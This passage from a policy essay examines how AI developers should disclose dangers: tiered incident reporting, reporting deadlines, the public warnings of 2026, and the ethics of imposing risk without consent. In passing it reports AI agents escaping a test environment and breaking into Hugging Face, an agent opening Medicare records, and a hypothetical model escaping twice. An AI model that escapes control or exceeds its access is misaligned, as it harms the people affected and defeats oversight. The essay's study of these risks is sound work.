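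The workshop's participants favoured tiered disclosure, in which different recipients get different amounts of detail. They had in mind models of how AI could cause a disaster. General findings would go to a wide audience, and detailed scenarios only to trusted technical bodies. The same approach would suit incident reports. For something like the Medicare case, the tiers might be:

| Recipient | What it receives | When |
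|---|---|---|
| Operator of the affected system | Everything, including how the agent got in | Within a day or two |
| Operators of similar systems, and other developers | The method, without the name of the affected system | Within days |
| People whose records the agent opened | What it saw, and how to protect themselves | Once the operator has closed the gap |
| Everyone | The dates, the developer, the kind of system, who received the warning and what they did | After the repair, or after a fixed period if there is no repair |

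With the earlier numbers, if a tiered system kept reporting at 85% and got officials to act on 65% of reports, 55% of incidents would get a proper response, more than under secrecy or full publicity. Companies and officials would most like to drop the requirement in the last row of the table, because it could embarrass them both. A fixed deadline makes it harder to delay, much as Project Zero's 90-day deadline does for software makers.

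Tiers don't remove every conflict. A developer might still keep quiet to avoid being named in the last tier, and some participants thought safe harbours, meaning limits on legal liability for those who disclose, would help. Safe harbours should protect the act of reporting, not the conduct that caused the harm. Otherwise a company could carelessly injure people and escape responsibility by reporting promptly.

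### When officials hear too late

A government can lose its capacity to act while it waits for a report. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) lists fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wants governments to preserve the option of a halt. He considers four of the fifteen reversible, including the political influence of AI companies, and six difficult to reverse. He considers the other five almost impossible to reverse, including the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

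His reason is partly that training an advanced model may take 10,000 or even 100,000 specialised chips, which are hard to hide, while the finished model can run on a few. The weights of the largest freely available models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy. A company that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to other countries that no copy survived.

Barnett's argument bears on reporting deadlines, although he doesn't discuss them. A government that hears about a dangerous model before training can try to stop the training run at a few large data centres. If it hears afterwards, it has to make sure that nobody misuses or steals the model. Once thieves have copied the weights or the developer has released them, it may be able to do little except prepare hospitals and repair software. A late report still has some value because these preparations can save many lives,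 but it comes too late for the measures that would have protected the most people.

The present rules pay little attention to warning officials before training begins. Kolt and colleagues proposed telling governments about planned training runs, but the regular confidential reports under the state laws cover models that a developer is already using. Developers send these reports every three months by default. In California they can choose a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the state's office must agree to any change. Under the European Code, the model report is due before a model goes on the market, which is early enough to stop the release but too late to stop the training.

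Requiring reports at an earlier stage would bring more false alarms, and officials could receive more reports than they can handle, like the volunteer programmers who asked Anthropic to slow down. Rules could limit this by basing deadlines on how quickly the chance to act will disappear. A routine test result could wait for the quarterly summary, but a developer should report the theft of a powerful model's weights within hours, before anybody gets hurt.

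The timing also matters to the public, because people who can't restrain a developer themselves may be able to press a government to do it, but only while the government still can. If voters learn of a dangerous model after thieves have copied it, they can help remove the minister who ignored the warning, but that won't recover the copies.

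## Public warnings about AI to people who cannot reduce the risk alone

Hardly anyone can stop a dangerous AI model alone. In the second half of 2026, people who build these models warned about them in an open letter, essays, a share prospectus and anonymous interviews, and anyone who followed the news could learn of the warnings. But most were meant for other audiences, and ordinary readers learned little about what they could do.

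### Whom the warnings of 2026 addressed

On 28 July employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and 1,324 by the time the blogger Willison quoted it. The signatories wrote that AI companies might be close to automating their own research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control the results, and that competition discouraged each company and country from slowing down alone. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary. They did not yet ask for a slowdown or ask the general public to do anything.

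Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had signed the letter, and he went further on 12 September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that developers must improve their models more slowly. He proposed three steps: AI companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on common limits with their governments' help, and governments would negotiate with authoritarian states. He also wrote that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, but none of his three steps gives the public a role.

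Four days later Senator Bernie Sanders held a private briefing for senators of both parties. The speakers were the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, the physicist Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Cotra had investigated an incident in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hinton thought lawmakers had "maybe a year, but not much more than a year" to act, according to NDTV Profit's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton Warns Congress To Act* (2026). The public did not hear the discussion, but Hinton told reporters afterwards that AI would get out of control unless people slowed it down.

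Anthropic was meanwhile preparing to sell shares. *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that the 261-page main body of the company's draft prospectus had about 80 pages of risk factors and 48 on its business. The version Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October had 93 pages of risks out of 335, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

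In November more than two dozen unnamed people told a reporter about debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Mills (2026) wrote in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believed their companies could safely release their most powerful models, and that some wanted to stop training new ones. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, responded that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees", as quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

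| Warning | Addressee | What the authors wanted from the addressee |
|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier", July | US government | Support for an international effort to build tools for slowing AI |
| Amodei's essay, September | AI companies and governments | Outside evaluators, shared limits and international agreements |
| Hinton's briefing, September | Members of Congress | Safeguards within about a year |
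| Anthropic's prospectus, September and October | Investors | A decision about whether to buy shares |
| Employees' accounts, November | The public, through a reporter | Nothing specific |

The letter, the essay and the briefing mostly followed the capacity criterion, since they addressed people who could change what AI companies do. Casar's remark is closer to the exposure criterion of warning those at risk.

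American law requires a company's prospectus to describe its risks so that people can decide whether to invest. But an investor normally can't lose more than the price of the shares, while someone who owns no shares could lose their life and has no similar legal right to a description of that risk. They have to find it in a document written for investors, which describes a catastrophe mainly as something that could "adversely affect our business". CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* quotes Anthropic's admission that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident. That matters at least as much to the possible victims as to the shareholders, because there may be nobody who can compensate them.

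### What a developer owes the people it endangers

Someone who chooses to put other people at risk owes them a justification and a chance to object, even if they have no way to escape. This applies to an AI developer, who helps to create the danger, hopes to profit from the product that poses it, and could stop. Sommer saw no point in a warning that nobody could act on, but he was thinking of asteroids, which people don't create.

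This principle needs limits, because people put one another at risk all the time. Lighting a gas stove slightly raises the chance that the flat next door will burn down, yet people do it without asking the neighbour's permission. The American philosopher Judith Thomson, in *The Realm of Rights* (1990), doubted that people have a right against every risk that others impose on them. A right against large risks is easier to defend, and some people at AI companies think the risk from their work is very large. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within ten years at more than 10%. Others would give a far lower figure, but even a chance of one in 1,000 would roughly equal the average American's risk of dying on the road over ten years.

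In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson presumes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risk by others, then asks what can override that right. He answers that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Road traffic can pass this test because drivers endanger one another and all of them travel faster.

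AI might meet the second half of Hansson's test, that the system works to the advantage of the people exposed, if Amodei is right that it could cure most major diseases in five to ten years. Fairness is harder to show, because a farmer in Malawi who has never used a computer faces the same risk of extinction as an Anthropic shareholder, imposes no such risk in return, and has no assurance of getting the medicines. The test doesn't directly require anyone to warn the farmer. But if the companies keep their estimates of the danger to themselves, neither he nor anyone speaking for him can check whether the system works to his advantage.

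Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), an act is wrong if any principle that allowed it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. Small benefits to many people can't simply be added up to outweigh a great burden on one person, so a developer has to consider how its conduct affects each individual.

Suppose, with invented figures, that fast development carries a 2% chance of killing everyone within ten years. It would also give a 70-year-old cancer patient a treatment that adds 10 percentage points to her chance of surviving those years, for a net gain of about 8 points. A healthy ten-year-old would gain only 0.1 points from better medicine, for a net loss of nearly 2 points. If slower development would halve the danger and still bring the patient her treatment in time, the child's parents could reasonably reject a principle that allowed the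 faster pace. If the delay would kill the patient, both she and the child have a serious complaint.

Scanlon's test concerns what people *could* reject, which a developer might try to work out without telling anyone. It would then be judging its own case, with a fortune depending on the answer. It also doesn't know how the patient and the child's parents weigh these things, and they can correct its mistakes only if they know what it is doing.

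### Whether a political decision can replace individual consent

Eight billion people can't each consent to the development of AI. Some are infants, and some would refuse whatever the odds. If every refusal counted as a veto, nobody could build a power station either. *Informed Consent Out of Context* (Hansson, 2006) similarly argues that a rule designed for individual patients does not transfer well to decisions that affect many people at once.

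A political decision can partly replace individual consent. A parliament can vote to build a dam without asking each person in the valley below to agree, and those who lose the vote can campaign to reverse it. That gives them some reason to accept the risk, but much less if the government never told them that the dam might burst. Jason Wolfe, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, applied the same reasoning to AI. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger thezvi quotes him as arguing that democratic decisions are impossible without the necessary information, and that the public needs it as well as policymakers.

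Elected representatives make many decisions using secret information. Voters don't know where their country's missile submarines are, but they know that the submarines exist and can vote for a party that would scrap them. The same division between secret details and public knowledge of the risk would suit AI. It is reasonable to tell senators in a closed briefing how a model escaped from its test environment, but the public can't agree to the building of more models that might escape unless it knows about that risk.

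The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei's argument that laws take time to pass, so companies should also set voluntary standards together. This is sensible if the danger is close, and such an agreement might well save lives, but it can't replace the public's consent, because nobody elected the companies.

People outside a developer's country have a bigger problem, since American voters cannot authorise anything on behalf of Kenyans. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that development would be safe and there was "strong public buy-in". The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures. The statement makes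 something like public consent a condition of going ahead, but does not specify whose support would count or how to measure it.

A developer can't infer consent from the popularity of its products. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,023 American adults in June 2025, 50% were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and only 10% were more excited than concerned. That spring, Gallup found that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if they slowed development. In the Future of Life Institute's own poll of 2,000 adults that autumn, 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI until it was proven safe, or ever. The institute wanted that answer, and all three polls came before the incidents and warnings of 2026. People can also favour rules without caring enough to change their vote. Still, a developer has no reason to assume from these results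 that the people it endangers have agreed.

### What exposed people can do

People who cannot directly make an AI model safe can still make it harder to build. Anthropic told its investors in a filing that community opposition to data centres, public backlash after a safety incident and "sweeping regulatory responses" could hurt its business. Companies list many unlikely events in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, but Anthropic wrote that data centres had already prompted public controversy and regulatory scrutiny.

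Voters can ask candidates about specific proposals. Mint's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns humans running out of time* describes a proposal by Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, to require developers to keep the technical ability to slow, pause or shut down systems that pose serious risks. Sanders proposed banning superintelligence and pausing advanced AI development until safety rules are in place.

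Lawsuits are a less promising way to prevent a catastrophe. American federal courts generally require plaintiffs to show an injury that has happened or is imminent, which is hard to do for a disaster that may never happen. People already harmed by a smaller incident have a better case, and their lawyers may obtain internal documents that reveal the risk to everyone else.

Only a few people can refuse to work on AI, but they have unusual influence. According to a count that thezvi reproduced, which used staff numbers from LinkedIn, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed the July letter. Many were senior researchers who would be hard to replace. An Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned in September. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) quotes his warning that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives".

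Refusing to buy is a much weaker option for most people. Two customers provided nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), so the managers of those firms have far more leverage than someone who cancels a subscription. A boycott also doesn't directly stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

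Some people can store water, spare medicine and a little cash, which would help a family through a cyberattack that cut off electricity for a week. These supplies would give almost no protection against an AI system that had escaped human control and could kill most people. Anyone who recommends them in a public warning should say which danger they would help with.

### One vote among millions

Public warnings about AI may be worthwhile even though each person's effect on the risk is very small. For comparison, *What Is the Probability Your Vote Will Make a Difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2012) estimated that an average American had a one in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election.

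A tiny chance of preventing an enormous harm can be worth an hour of someone's time. Suppose a catastrophe would kill all 340 million Americans, and electing one candidate rather than another would lower its chance by one in 1,000. On average, that would save 340,000 lives, and a single vote would save about one 176th of a life. Few other ways of spending an hour save as much. But the voter needs to know which candidate would lower the risk, because a vote for the wrong one does harm on the same scale. An uninformed voter has no reason to expect to do any good, so the value of the vote depends partly on the quality of the warning.

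The objection also confuses a citizen's choice about how to use one vote with a developer's choice about whether to inform millions of people at once. If a developer's warning changed the vote of one person in 200 in an electorate of 150 million, it would change 750,000 votes. People also organise, as workers in Cloquet did when their union won medical checks that none of them could have got alone.

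### Whether the warnings changed anything

Several changes followed the warnings of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the July letter. After Amodei's September essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to admit outside evaluators too. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) reported that Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence had called for similar steps across the industry. It also outlined a law that would include audits, risk assessments and speed limits on AI that improves itself.

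It is hard to tell how much of this the warnings caused. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported Altman's statement that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language, so the company's endorsement is poor evidence that the letter persuaded anyone there. Amodei names the Hugging Face attack as one of two reasons for changing his mind. That attack became public before the signatories published the letter, and he might have written the same essay if nobody had signed anything.

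Congress had still passed no major AI regulation when Hinton briefed it in September. President Trump had dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "HOAX", and China called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. So the visible changes were mostly voluntary, and companies can reverse them when competition gets harder. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down by itself.

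### Whether fear makes helpless people switch off

A warning could also backfire if it makes people who feel unable to act refuse to think about the danger. Psychologists have tested frightening messages for decades, mostly about health, and three reviews of those experiments reach different conclusions about how such people respond.

Witte and Allen (2000), in *A Meta-Analysis of Fear Appeals*, found that stronger appeals to fear were slightly more persuasive. The strength of the appeal had a correlation of 0.14 with attitudes, 0.11 with intentions and 0.15 with behaviour. Strong appeals changed behaviour most when the message also gave people an effective action they felt able to take. Strong appeals without such an action produced the most defensive reactions, such as avoiding the subject.

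*Threatening Communication* (Peters, Ruiter and Kok, 2013) counted only experiments that separately varied the threat and people's ability to act, and that measured what people did. Six studies qualified. In those, a more threatening message changed behaviour only when people strongly believed they could do something effective.

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) combined 127 papers covering 27,372 people. Frightening messages had an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations, which means that a typical person who saw one was more persuaded than about 61% of the comparison group. The effect was 0.43 when the message assured people that they could act effectively and 0.21 when it did not. The review found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

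The reviews disagree partly because they measured different outcomes. Tannenbaum and colleagues combined attitudes and intentions with behaviour, while Peters and colleagues looked only at behaviour. Both could be right if frightened people who have no way to act become more worried but don't change their behaviour. For AI, a change of attitude could still matter, since politicians pay attention to what voters think. But the experiments mostly concerned actions such as getting vaccinated, which protect the person who takes them. Writing to a senator about AI is different, and it may not feel effective even to someone who does it.

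All three reviews support including something people can do, but none shows that a warner should stay silent if there is little to include. The reviews also measure persuasion, whereas a warning based on consent is meant to give people a chance to object. If a woman understands the danger but does nothing because she decides that the medical benefits are worth it, she has still had that chance.

### Whether the companies gain from their warnings

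*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) reported that, to experts and former government evaluators, the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. The warnings came when both companies wanted to sell shares and midterm elections were approaching. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, complained that talk of extinction distracted people from present harms, including the military use of AI to kill. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

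Amodei's essay gives the critics some support. He wrote that a coordinated strategy would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". If all companies slow down together, the leaders keep their lead, and a newcomer may find it harder to catch up. Regulators should look closely at any safety agreement that the market leaders wrote.

Other evidence fits the charge less well. In September OpenAI held back a new model that had done badly in safety tests, and Altman signalled that the company would not go ahead with its share listing while the risks were growing. Trevor Noren, an investment researcher, told the Los Angeles Times that misbehaving models gave small investors every reason to question whether Anthropic could keep growing. Anthropic's shares fell below their offering price on the day Mills published her report, though share prices fall for many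 reasons. The people who spoke to her said they feared their own executives would put profits first, which is unlikely to promote their companies.

A company can profit from a true warning, so its motives are a better guide to what it will leave out than to whether the danger is real. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting AI development, criticised the July letter as too mild. It opened with the claim that AI could create a "dramatically better future" but that this was "not guaranteed". Soares pointed out that engineers who thought a bridge had even a 2% chance of collapsing would not start with how much it might improve people's commutes. thezvi agrees that the letter played down the danger, but thinks its vagueness brought in signatures. Those signatures may have justified the vagueness in a letter to Washington, but they don't in a warning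 to the public, who need to know what the signatories fear.

Shoker thinks the companies talk too much about extinction, and Soares thinks they play it down. Both could be right about a company that mentions an enormous future danger in vague terms and avoids specifics about its present conduct. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) highlights Amodei's admission that Anthropic is still "choosing what to include and omit" in its published safety reports.

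Employees can fill some of these gaps if their contracts allow it. In 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns outside the companies, The Hill reported. Casar's proposal would work best as a public hearing with named witnesses, because nobody can cross-examine two dozen anonymous sources. The witnesses could give any dangerous technical details in a closed session. They might be mistaken or have interests of their own, including shares in the company, but the public would hear from someone other than the chief executive.

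### What a warning should contain

A warning to people with little direct capacity has to be honest about how little they can do and still help them use the influence they have. An invented notice from an AI developer might read:

> Our newest model has twice escaped from the computers we test it on, though it hurt nobody. We think there is between a one in 1,000 and a one in 50 chance that a later model will cause mass deaths within ten years. Some researchers think the chance is much higher, and others think it is close to zero. You cannot protect yourself from this at home. Congress will vote in March on a bill that would let the government stop us from training such models. Your representative will have a vote, and the committee is accepting comments until 10 February. We would probably lose money if the bill passed. We have not published how the model escaped, because other people could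 copy the method. Independent evaluators have the full account and will publish their own assessment on 1 February.

The notice gives the probability as a range because nobody can honestly give a single figure, and it includes the disagreement so that readers don't mistake the company's estimate for fact. It names the decision, the people who will make it and the date so that readers can comment, but it doesn't claim that one comment will protect them. It also discloses the company's financial interest and explains what the company has withheld. The evaluators' report appears before comments close, so readers can check the company's account before they respond.

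The notice does not tell readers which side to take. A developer that asks people to accept or refuse a risk should leave the answer to them. A campaign group can write a direct instruction such as "Tell your senator to vote yes", which the research on fear might support. The developer should also publish the notice in January, because by April the vote will be over and the company may already have trained the next model.
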